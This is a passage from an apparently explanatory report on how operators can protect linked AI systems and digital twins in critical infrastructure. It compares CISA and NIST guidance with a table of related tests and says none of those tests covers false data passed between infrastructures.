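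Companies therefore need to know what their systems have in common. CISA tells operators to list their AI components and any other components that rely on them, and to ask vendors where their models come from. Voas and colleagues point out that developers may also build one twin's specification on top of another's, so tampering with the original could affect every twin based on it. They suggest comparing a specification's digital fingerprint with a published one, which would reveal later tampering but not an error in the original.

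A dependency map can show which connections to cut and which other companies to warn about an error, but it doesn't stop the error by itself. Thapa and colleagues say tools for listing AI components are still immature. Repetto and Canavese's proposed models of linked city systems might eventually help with this task.

The table compares the guidance with tests of related measures.

| Measure | Who recommends it | Related test |
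|---|---|---|
| Map AI dependencies | CISA, Thapa and colleagues | None reported in either document |
| Limit what AI may command | CISA, Thapa and colleagues | *BALLAST* let a twin only block network changes, in one simulated water plant |
| Keep an independent fallback | CISA | Korkali and colleagues simulated a grid with battery-powered communications |
| Check data passed between twins | Voas and colleagues | Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested a flow-balance check inside one twin |
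| Use independently built models | Voas and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between detectors |
| Send data out of the plant one way | CISA | None reported by CISA |

CISA's guidance is voluntary, and both it and the NIST report contain recommendations, not experimental results. Most of the related tests cover a single system. Korkali and colleagues' simulation is the only one in the table that spans two infrastructures, and it tests the effects of failed communications, not of false data.
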